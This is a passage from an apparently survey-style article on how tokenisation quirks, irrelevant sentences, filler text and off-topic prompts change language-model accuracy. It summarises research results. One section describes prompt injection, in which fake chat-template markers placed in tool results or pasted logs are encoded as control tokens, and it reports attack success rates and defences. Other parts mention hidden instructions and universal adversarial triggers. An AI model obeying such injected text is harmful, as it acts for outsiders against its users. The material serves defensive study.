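| Bytes | E0 A4 9F | E8 83 BD |

The tokeniser splits these six bytes into two tokens, E0 A4 and 9F E8 83 BD, so the last byte of the Hindi letter falls at the start of the second token. That byte carries six bits, so the first token could be the start of any of 64 characters. In normal Hindi text, the model has often seen the token that follows, but here it must combine two tokens that probably never appeared together in training.

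Jang and colleagues built up to 100 such pairs for each of five models, choosing characters from different scripts. They used only the better-trained half of each vocabulary, judged by Land and Bartolo's indicators, so that glitch tokens would not explain the result. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model could not repeat it in any of four prompts. For comparison, they tested pairs of complete tokens with similar training, and then the original phrases again with each character kept whole:

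| Model | Complete tokens | Incomplete tokens | Same phrases, characters kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Command R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

This is consistent with the tolerance that Zheng and colleagues found, because the split that fails here is the canonical one, while the non-canonical split usually works. If unusual splits were the main problem, the last column should have the most failures, but in four of five models it has far fewer than the column before it. For a rare string, the canonical tokens may never have appeared together in the model's training data.

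The tasks also differ. Zheng and colleagues mostly split familiar words into smaller pieces, and the rest of the sentence helped the model recover their meaning. Jang and colleagues required models to copy a meaningless phrase exactly, so one wrong character counted as a failure. Their result is therefore little evidence of whether such a phrase would spoil the rest of a translation.

Command R's results remain unexplained. Most of its phrases mixed Hebrew and Korean, but in a test of 38 such phrases on Llama, keeping characters whole reduced failures from 32 to 20. Developers can avoid incomplete tokens by forbidding merges across character boundaries or by removing them before training.

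### Control tokens in ordinary text

The markers that a chat template puts between messages are usually control tokens, which are single vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose. In Qwen3, the tokeniser can encode the twelve-character marker that opens a message as either one control token or six ordinary tokens.

The software should produce the control token only when the template inserts the marker. Suppose a programmer pastes in a chat log and asks why it is badly formatted. If the tokeniser converts the log's markers into control tokens, the model receives what looks like the end of the programmer's message and the start of another, instead of text to examine. Outsiders can exploit the same fault for prompt injection.

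Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) checked 256 widely downloaded chat tokenisers in *Nameless Tokenization* and found that all convert typed markers by default. Land and Bartolo found a stranger case in StarCoder2, whose vocabulary lacks a token for one rare byte, so text containing that byte produces the end-of-document marker.

A model can be much more likely to follow a fake message when its markers are encoded as control tokens than when the same text is encoded as ordinary tokens. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) put fake messages into tool results and changed only how the tokeniser encoded the markers. In three of four model families, the attacks succeeded 39 to 66 percentage points less often with ordinary tokens. In Qwen3-8B the difference was only 8 points, because the model could recognise the markers from their text while reasoning.

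The usual remedy is a tokeniser setting that encodes markers in messages as ordinary text. It covers only tokens that developers have listed as "special", and many developers have not listed the markers for tool calls and reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that, even with the setting on, 56.6% of the tokenisers failed to encode at least one marker as ordinary text.

Another approach is to alter the markers before tokenisation, but this damages text that is about them. Yang and colleagues gave five models 200 tasks that involved copying, identifying, counting or blacking out markers:

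| Treatment of markers in messages | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|
| Convert to control tokens (the default) | 8.5% |
| Delete | 2.2% |
| Replace with a placeholder | 23.0% |
| Escape (respell with full-width look-alikes) | 24.1% |
| Encode as ordinary tokens | 59.9% |

The default does badly partly because a model that copies the marker may write the control token that ends its reply. The last row shows Yang and colleagues' own method, which removes the tokeniser's rule for turning typed markers into control tokens and has the template insert the real ones directly. Ordinary messages keep the same tokens, and accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for the default.

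The method doesn't stop a model from being misled by how a marker looks. When the real system message contained only the task, fake system messages succeeded more often with the method (68.0%) than without it (46.9%). The method helped most clearly when the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data. In that case, it reduced the success rate of fake user messages in Llama-3.1-8B from 98.3% to 50.0%.

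### What cleaning the text costs

Unicode normalisation replaces different spellings of a character with one standard spelling. The cautious form, NFC, merges only spellings that Unicode treats as fully equivalent. A stronger form, NFKC, also removes many differences in style:

| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" plus a combining accent | é | é |
| Full-width "Ａ" | Ａ | A |
| x² | x² | x2 |
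| Cyrillic "а" | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged |

In Altıntaş and colleagues' tests, the one model whose tokeniser applied NFKC lost only 11% on decorative letters, compared with the average of 53%. However, such a model cannot faithfully read or write that styling. NFKC can also alter mathematics, as the third row shows, and it can undo other protections, for example by restoring the original control markers after the software has respelled them in full-width characters.

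Neither form removes Cyrillic look-alikes, and replacing every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin one would ruin Russian text. Rules for a particular script are safer. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that merging the Arabic and Persian versions of two letters can improve translation. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) found that such rules shortened input slightly, from 1.695 to 1.663 tokens per word.

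Stripping invisible characters needs similar care. The zero-width non-joiner is part of standard Persian spelling, as in the word for "I go", and the zero-width joiner combines emoji, so removing it splits the emoji of a woman at a computer into a woman and a laptop. *Institutional Books* (2026), which cleans scanned books, removes zero-width spaces but keeps both of these characters for Arabic, Persian and Indic scripts. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) removes both from model output before scoring it, because some models insert them by mistake. Deleting all invisible characters would also remove the hidden instructions that some models could read and follow in *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026).

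Even a harmless-looking change to code, a password or a file name can break an exact match. It is safer to use the cleaned text for searching and keep the original for copying.

Tokenisers that read single bytes avoid some of these problems, but they make the input much longer. In Altıntaş and colleagues' experiment, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser. The byte-level model's average loss across all the alterations was 22%, only slightly better than the overall average of 24%.

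### Training on varied splits

Developers can instead leave the text unchanged and train the model on several ways of splitting it. One method, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some of the merges that join smaller pieces into larger ones, so the same word gets split in different ways during training. This adds work in training but none when people use the model.

The evidence for the benefit is mixed. Steger and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles about the letters in words. After ordinary training, random splits cut its accuracy by 29.8%. After training on varied splits, its accuracy stayed nearly constant as the splits became finer, and it lost no accuracy on text split the standard way.

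Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, each split in 30 different ways. Across languages, its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text, so the relative loss from random splits barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Training on 30 identical copies of each question gave 73.7% on random splits, so most of the improvement there came from more practice with the questions. Steger and colleagues found much larger gains in robustness, possibly because they used about 10,000 examples and tested the model on the same kind of puzzle it was trained on.

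## Irrelevant facts and filler text

Text can distract a model even without rare tokens, hidden characters or long repetitions. The best-known test, GSM-IC (IC stands for "irrelevant context"), adds one plain English sentence to a school arithmetic problem. Shi and colleagues built it from 100 GSM8K problems that a model had solved with at least one of their prompts.

### One extra sentence

In one problem, a bar of soap costs 8 dollars and lasts Maria two months. The question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is 48 dollars. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every ten months.

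Codex, an older OpenAI model, had solved the original problem step by step. With the extra sentence, it assumed Maria bought a bar every month and answered 96 dollars. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions first, it assumed she bought soap every ten months and answered 960 dollars. When prompted to write a program, it got 192. Only the answer of 960 used the neighbour's ten months; in the other two cases, the sentence disrupted the reasoning without entering the calculation.

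Shi and colleagues made 58,052 such variants from templates, checked by hand that the added sentences did not affect the answers, and tested 4,000 of them. The table shows Codex's accuracy with four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Same, told it may ignore irrelevant information | Same, majority vote of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
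| Worked example, smaller questions first | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 93.4% |
| Worked example, as a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| No example, "think step by step" | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% | 64.3% |

The instruction in the fourth column was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Adding an irrelevant sentence to the worked example helped about as much, raising the step-by-step score from 72.4% to 76.8%.

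Voting helped most, but part of that gain is unrelated to distraction, because voting also improves answers to the original problems. With the step-by-step prompt, it raised accuracy on the originals from 95% to 96%. Distraction, measured as the difference in accuracy between the two runs, fell from 22.6 points to 7.9.

Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems a model solved in every variant. The best prompt with the original worked example yielded 18. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised this to 25, and voting instead raised it to 45. The measure is strict because each problem had about 40 variants. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each variant would solve every variant of only about 45 problems.

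The results are now mainly of historical interest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that newer reasoning models kept high accuracy on GSM-IC no matter how long they reasoned. Later tests have had to use more distractors, or distractors that are harder to tell apart from the real problem.

### Wrong paths and wrong arithmetic

A wrong final answer on GSM-IC could mean that the model used the wrong facts or miscalculated with the right ones. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that distinguishes these two errors.

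Each problem starts as a graph whose nodes are quantities, with arrows running from each quantity to those that depend on it. The program picks a path of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds distractors that aren't needed to compute it. Arrows may run from the path to a distractor but never back, so a distractor can depend on quantities in the path without affecting the answer. The program then turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

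In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The model must find the number of Meat Markets. To keep numbers small, the test takes remainders after division by 5, so the answer is 1 instead of 16. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus. A second defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities above. A model may compute this sum correctly, but the answer does not require it.

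The test has two main measures. Path accuracy requires the model to use every necessary quantity and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right.

On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, because a model can still reach the right number after taking unnecessary steps or defining a symbol badly. The easiest version already had one distractor, so these figures don't show how many of the errors at that level were due to distraction.

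Yang and colleagues describe the error rate *E* as a power of the number of distractors *m*:

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta}$$

For Grok-3-Beta, they estimate δ at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. The exponent of 0.49 does not fit the step accuracies well, because it implies that going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 3.8. The error rate was already 57% with one distractor, so it could not double. The exponents are less useful for predicting the number of errors than as evidence that distractors do more harm in longer problems.

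The training experiments are more informative because they include clean problems. Yang and colleagues trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 problems each, with different numbers of distractors, and measured step accuracy:

| Training problems | Tested with distractors | Tested on clean problems | Tested on longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% |
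| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| A medium number | 65.8% | 69.4% | 7.2% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 78.1% | 15.3% |

The model trained only on clean problems lost 46 points when distractors were added, while the model trained with many distractors lost only about 4. The second model also did as well as the first on clean problems. Training with few distractors was a poor compromise because it lowered the score on clean problems by nearly 15 points, for no obvious reason.

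On problems with distractors, a model trained without them took a wrong path 58.7% of the time and took the right path but miscalculated 5.4% of the time. After training with distractors, these figures were 25.3% and 1.5%. Most of the harm therefore came from choosing the wrong quantities, although irrelevant facts also seem to disturb the arithmetic.

The best model's accuracy on longer problems rose from 18.6% to 24.2% when a second model scored partial solutions so that the program could drop bad ones early. All of this training used one very small model, and larger models might need less help.

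### What makes a distractor harmful

Shi and colleagues varied the topic, names and numbers in their added sentences. With the step-by-step prompt, Codex's accuracy was:

| Feature of the added sentence | Resembles the problem | Differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Person (such as "Maria's neighbour" or a new name) | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Size of the number | 70.2% | 74.6% |

The topic of the irrelevant text mattered most, and whether its numbers were plausible mattered least. The second result is a little surprising, because a number of the right size is easier to use in a calculation by mistake.

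Resemblance also matters in more realistic inputs. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to 11 existing benchmarks. They used random documents, random past conversations, and text that another language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are some of the scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Task | Clean | Random document | Random conversation | Look-alike text |
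|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Mixed hard reasoning (BBEH-Mini) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Retail tasks with tools (TauBench) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Look-alike text severely hurt performance when the answer had to come from documents, but it was no worse than random text in competition mathematics. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas a model answering from documents has to select which ones to rely on. Some look-alike documents may also suggest a wrong answer, which would make them closer to false evidence than to irrelevant text.

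The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a model with 8 billion parameters and uses the harmonic mean, an average that very low scores dominate. That model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled the harmonic mean down. The plain average of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a smaller but still large drop of about 45%.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the distractors into five groups by how similar they were to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the extra reasoning probably went into deciding whether similar text was relevant. With more look-alike distractors, up to ten per question, the models' word predictions also became less certain.

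The effect of position is less clear. Shi and colleagues always put the irrelevant sentence just before the question, while Yang and colleagues shuffled theirs among the relevant facts. Neither design can show whether the same sentence would do less harm elsewhere.

### How unrelated words weaken an answer

A model can be distracted by words that it does not use in its reasoning. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models give a higher probability to tokens that have appeared in the input, whether or not they are relevant, and called this "contextual entrainment". The effect can also help. When the prompt was "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations were words such as "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about the language of Russia before the prompt changed them to words such as "Spanish".

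When a sentence about computers came before "The capital of Germany is", the score for "Berlin" itself fell, which a boost for the wrong words does not explain. Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models' stored associations with the subject, Germany, were still intact, but a small group of attention heads that normally draw on the question had changed. These heads gave part of their attention to the extra sentence, and they contributed more towards words like "computers" and less towards "Berlin". The score for "Berlin" fell mainly because the heads contributed less from the question itself.

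The researchers then stopped about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of useful context. They also tried replacing the output of all the attention heads in the middle layers with what it would have been without the added text. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost score for the right answer, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of added text that contained the answer.

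### Stories that shift moral judgements

Irrelevant text can also change answers that depend on judgement. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) based their test on psychology experiments in which smells or noise appeared to affect how people treated others. They chose 30 everyday scenes from a research database of short personal stories and reworded them to address the reader as "you". Some scenes were pleasant, such as a picnic, and others were unpleasant, such as a foul smell. They left out serious events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from a duty. They placed each scene before a moral choice and joined the two with the word "Later".

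In one set of choices, one option was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. Unpleasant scenes lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the better option by 29.7 percentage points on average. But across the tested models, unpleasant scenes lowered this probability by at most 9 points more than neutral scenes did, so most of Llama's drop came from the presence of a story rather than its mood.

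Mood mattered much more when the models judged other people's behaviour. Unpleasant scenes made Gemma-3-4B more likely to call an action wrong, by 48 percentage points compared with no scene and 53 compared with a neutral one. When the models judged longer accounts of real disputes from Reddit, the scenes still shifted their verdicts, but the direction varied between models.

Apart from GPT-4.1, the models tested on these scenes had 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the large shifts in Llama and Gemma may not occur in much larger models.

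### Whether length alone does harm

Adding irrelevant text also makes the input longer, so accuracy could fall because of the content, the length or both. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg showed in 2024 that irrelevant filler can lower performance, as Zhang and colleagues note in their work on made-up words.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether filler lowers accuracy even when models can find the facts. They put the facts at the start of the input, then filler, then the question. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU exam problems exactly, as many as it did without filler. Its accuracy at answering them still fell by 24.2%.

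Filler text lowered accuracy even on simple tasks. One task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. Adding about 7,000 tokens of essays cut Llama's accuracy from 96% to below 40%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with spaces. In one example, the prompt contained three facts: x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model restated all three facts, correctly worked out that x2 was 100, and then wrote that it did not know the value of x2.

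Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while a Gemini model gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude 3.5 lost 6.0 points on GSM8K but 67.6 on MMLU, a difference so large that something more specific than length probably contributed to it.

Spaces may not work as neutral text, though, because a long row of them is also a long repetition, which can itself disturb a model. Du and colleagues' strongest evidence therefore comes from a version in which the model could not attend to the filler at all. The facts and the question kept the positions they would have had with filler between them, and accuracy still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens.

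Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, challenges this conclusion. Hiding the filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and a model never meets such gaps in training. Liu repeated the comparison on MMLU with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and about 4,000 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text hidden from attention | 53.9% |
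| Spaces | 36.0% |

Visible neutral text did the least harm, hidden neutral text did more, and spaces did much more than either. Both of Du and colleagues' substitutes for harmless filler therefore seem to cause problems of their own. However, Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, so it could still do more harm at 30,000.

In Liu's main experiment, the input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When sentences about other codes replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. The share of attention on the correct sentence predicted errors far better than input length did.

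This contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because each of those longer inputs contained at least one other sentence that gave the river a different code. The question therefore had no single right answer, and a model that picked the other code was hardly distracted. In shorter inputs without such a conflict, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% across five models, even with many sentences about the codes of other things. Irrelevant sentences therefore did little harm to simple lookup, even when they closely resembled the right one, at least in inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens.

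Zhang and colleagues tested stronger models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens of made-up words. Even 10 tokens made some answers from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 unstable. GPT-5.5's losses on its worst-hit questions stopped growing after about 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. The affected questions also changed as the filler got longer. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had almost no correlation with those caused by 10,000 (0.08, where 1 is a perfect match).

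### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

Filler can also change how long a model works on a problem. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave reasoning models 400 mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays:

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
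|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The Shakespeare text did not confuse the models about the task. When their reasoning mentioned it, they briefly dismissed it as irrelevant. The reasoning they cut was mostly checking. In another test with Qwen3-32B, filler shortened the reasoning before the first possible answer by 12.4% and the reasoning after it by 36.1%.

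To see whether the filler itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that the model had nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write them again with different amounts of filler in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens of filler, and 46% with 16,000. Words that often introduce a check, such as "wait" and "alternatively", became less common with filler. The model's reported confidence in the same reasoning was also higher when filler was present.

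Less checking does not always lower accuracy. Checking fell most, by 74%, when Gemini answered hard science questions after an unrelated exchange, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Among the Olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones, where checks are more likely to catch a mistake.

The researchers also tried to restore the checks by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of the models' reasoning. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the prompt. When they removed Shakespeare before the check, accuracy reached 71.8%, close to its 72.7% on the problem alone. Qwen3.5 gained less, reaching 68.5% with Shakespeare and 69.3% without. These results give developers a reason to remove irrelevant text before a model checks its work, instead of only asking for another check.

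### When longer reasoning hurts

With other distractors, more reasoning makes models perform worse. Gema and colleagues asked models very easy counting questions whose answer was always two. For example, they might tell a model that it has an apple and an orange, add up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code, and then ask how many fruits it has.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As the researchers asked it to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to about 85% to 90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. Its reasoning often included the simple answer, then returned to the distractors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed stable with the probability statements and rose with more reasoning when the distractor was code.

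On questions with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This is the most dramatic result, but it is weaker evidence because the model determined how long it reasoned, and the researchers sorted its answers by length afterwards. A long answer may be a sign that the model was already confused, so the length need not have caused the error. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy did not fall in this way.

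The same problem affects Lee and colleagues' finding that accuracy declined as models used more reasoning tokens on inputs with distractors. They also found that giving models tools, such as a search program, improved their performance on clean inputs but worsened it on noisy ones. They suggest that models with tools rely too readily on irrelevant text and carry early mistakes into later steps.

A moderate amount of reasoning helps models handle meaningless filler. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a broad exam with made-up words in front, and found that telling it to work step by step reduced the average loss on its worst-hit tenth of questions from 19.7 points to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, most of the benefit came from moving from no reasoning to a low setting, and moving from medium to high did not reduce these losses further. High effort nearly eliminated calculation errors, but the model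 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

The kind of distractor probably explains much of the difference. Random letters give a model nothing to reason about, so it can spend extra steps on the real problem. A probability statement looks like part of the problem, so a model that reasons for longer has more chances to use it.

### Using every fact as a learned habit

Some of these mistakes may come from a reasonable habit of using every detail in a prompt. Shi and colleagues point out that most benchmark questions resemble exam questions, where everything is there for a reason. A model trained on many such questions should learn to treat each number as relevant. People also usually mention facts because they think them relevant, so a model that ignored details too readily would often miss something important. Gema and colleagues saw models trying to use all the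 information in a prompt, and acknowledge that this may be desirable.

Several results fit this explanation. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information helped, while telling it only to solve school mathematics problems made no significant difference. Adding worked examples without irrelevant facts could make Codex easier to distract. When the prompt also said it could ignore irrelevant information, going from one such example to four raised its accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 58.8% to 66.5%, but lowered its accuracy on GSM-IC problems with more than two steps from 76.0% to 70.6%. Training on problems that contained many irrelevant facts also removed most of the weakness in Yang and colleagues' small model.

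Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, likewise treat distraction as a problem of ability, not knowledge, because models answer the same questions correctly without the added text. They found that targeted training can make models more robust. However, the effect depends on the kind of training. With look-alike distractors, Qwen3-4B had an average score of 24.6 across Lee and colleagues' benchmarks. Training it to imitate good answers to noisy questions lowered the score to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful passage raised it to 33.4.

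Habit explains the effects of spaces, made-up words and Shakespeare much less well, because they contain no facts to put into a calculation. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small Olmo model on problems preceded by irrelevant text, so that it would learn not to cut its reasoning short. This largely worked: with 32,000 tokens of filler, the trained model wrote an average of 2,806 reasoning tokens per problem, against 2,869 with none. Its accuracy was still 2.3 points lower with filler than without, compared with a gap of 3.1 points before the training.

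## Nonsense and off-topic prompts that steer the answer

Irrelevant text can push many answers in the same direction, as well as making them less accurate. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated sentences from Wikipedia to questions about pictures. Models generally became less accurate and answered "no" more often, which random noise alone would not explain. The effects were stronger when the wording suggested that the sentences might be about the picture.

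### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for "universal triggers", short strings that push a model towards one chosen answer whatever the input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews made a small model class most of them as negative, cutting its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

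In another task, models had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. When the second sentence did follow, adding the word "nobody" to it made one model label it a contradiction 99.43% of the time. Triggers also worked on models that hadn't been used to find them. "Nobody" cut one such model's accuracy on the same kind of sentence from 90.9% to 0.5%. Wallace and colleagues linked such triggers to biases in the training data, which let models use certain words as shortcuts to an answer. That would also help explain why the triggers worked on other models.

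These models were far smaller and simpler than current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Strings that look meaningless to people can also replace whole instructions. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) substituted unintelligible prompts for ordinary ones and got similar responses from language models. These prompts too worked across models.

### Themes that leak into the answer

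Readable text can steer a model's answer through the associations of its words. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, called this "semantic leakage" and measured it in 13 models. A typical test says that a man likes koalas and asks the model to complete a sentence about his favourite food. If the model names something with eucalyptus more often than it does when the prompt leaves out koalas, the irrelevant fact has influenced the answer.

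*Guilt by Association* (2026) found that the leakage persisted even when the stated taste belonged to somebody else. In this test, Henry likes koalas, and the model has to complete a sentence about Michael's favourite food. The leakage therefore does not depend on the model making a reasonable guess about a person from that person's own tastes.

Models can do well with instructions that have nothing to do with the task. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested over 30 prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models learned the task as fast with many irrelevant or misleading prompts as with good ones. According to a summary of these results in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), models still did better with any instruction than with none.

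### Searching for off-topic prompts that help

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, turned this observation into a search. A spurious prompt is one that is unrelated to the task but still changes how the model performs it. Their search has five steps:

1. A generator model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 system messages for the model under test. Its instructions forbid any mention of the task's subject and any advice about being correct, and encourage unrelated characters, rituals and styles. Each message must still tell the model to answer the question and how to format the final line.
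2. A program rejects messages that contain task words. For mathematics, the forbidden words include "number", "fraction" and "calculate".
3. The model under test answers training questions with each remaining message, and the program ranks the messages by accuracy.
4. The generator rewrites the best five into 24 new ones. It does this three times, and each round uses mostly new questions.
5. The program compares the best messages on a separate set of questions, then measures the winner on test questions that the search never used.

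The winning message for Qwen3.5-27B on school mathematics casts the model as an archivist who burns each question until only one symbol is left. It also tells the model to use few words and not to describe the smoke or the paper.

Batorski and colleagues tested four models on seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, murder mysteries, medicine and other knowledge. They compared the spurious prompts with several general prompts, including a plain request to think step by step, and with PromptWizard, a program that optimises a prompt for a known task. The table shows average accuracy:

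| Model | Step by step | PromptWizard | Spurious, one per benchmark | Spurious, one for all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84% | 39.61% | 42.74% | 41.08% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.93% | 34.12% | 37.70% | 34.26% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.35% | 58.13% | 57.77% | 53.61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.79% | 67.99% | 73.24% | 73.26% |

The largest model gained more than 13 points on the step-by-step prompt, while the smallest gained nothing. For Llama, another general prompt scored 37.91%, slightly better than the spurious ones.

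### Selection and small test sets

Each winner is the best of up to 96 candidates. This selection should not inflate the winner's score, because the final test used new questions, but it makes the score limited evidence about off-topic text in general. A typical message about archivists may well do nothing or cause harm. The general prompts were not chosen through such a search, so a fairer comparison would pick the best of 96 ordinary prompts in the same way or report the average performance of the off-topic candidates.

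Selecting prompt text from random candidates can work well. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023) drew random strings from a model's vocabulary, without reference to the task, and found this a strong baseline for improving prompts.

Some of the test sets were small. The scores move in steps that imply about 100 questions for MATH500 (competition mathematics), 90 for GPQA (hard science) and 50 for MuSR (the murder mysteries). On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B's lead over PromptWizard was 4.9 points, or about four questions. On MuSR it trailed by 2 points, which is one question. Its lead on GSM8K, 92.0% against 83.1%, is much harder to put down to chance, because that test has over a thousand questions. (The section on testing resistance to distraction covers the statistics.)

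### Shorter answers as a likely explanation

The experiments limited every answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A model that reasons at length can reach this limit before giving its answer, so a prompt that makes it write less could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

Several results fit this explanation. On MMLU-Pro, the 27B model scored 41.9% with the step-by-step prompt here and 67.1% with the spurious one, while Alibaba's Qwen team reports 86.1%, so even the best prompts recovered only part of what the model can do with more room to write. On GSM8K, the lowest score, 47.3%, came from a prompt that makes the model write out similar problems before solving the real one. On OpenBookQA, whose multiple-choice questions are easy, every prompt scored between 91% and 97%, and the spurious prompts had no advantage.

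Many of the winning prompts forbid explanation and ask for one brief result. The single message that worked across all seven benchmarks for Qwen3.5-27B did as well as the seven separate prompts. It has no story, just a plain instruction about answer length, which tells the model to discard introductions, explanations and conclusions and output only the result.

Some of the winning MATH500 prompts are harder to explain this way. The one for Qwen3.5-27B asks for a description of a scribe copying a forbidden text by candlelight, which should make the answer longer if the model obeys. It scored 46.0%, compared with 33.0% for the step-by-step prompt and 50.7% for the instruction to output only the result. The paper doesn't report results with a higher limit or how many answers reached the limit, either of which would help show whether the limit explains these scores.

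Batorski and colleagues ran several controls, but none of them rules out this explanation:

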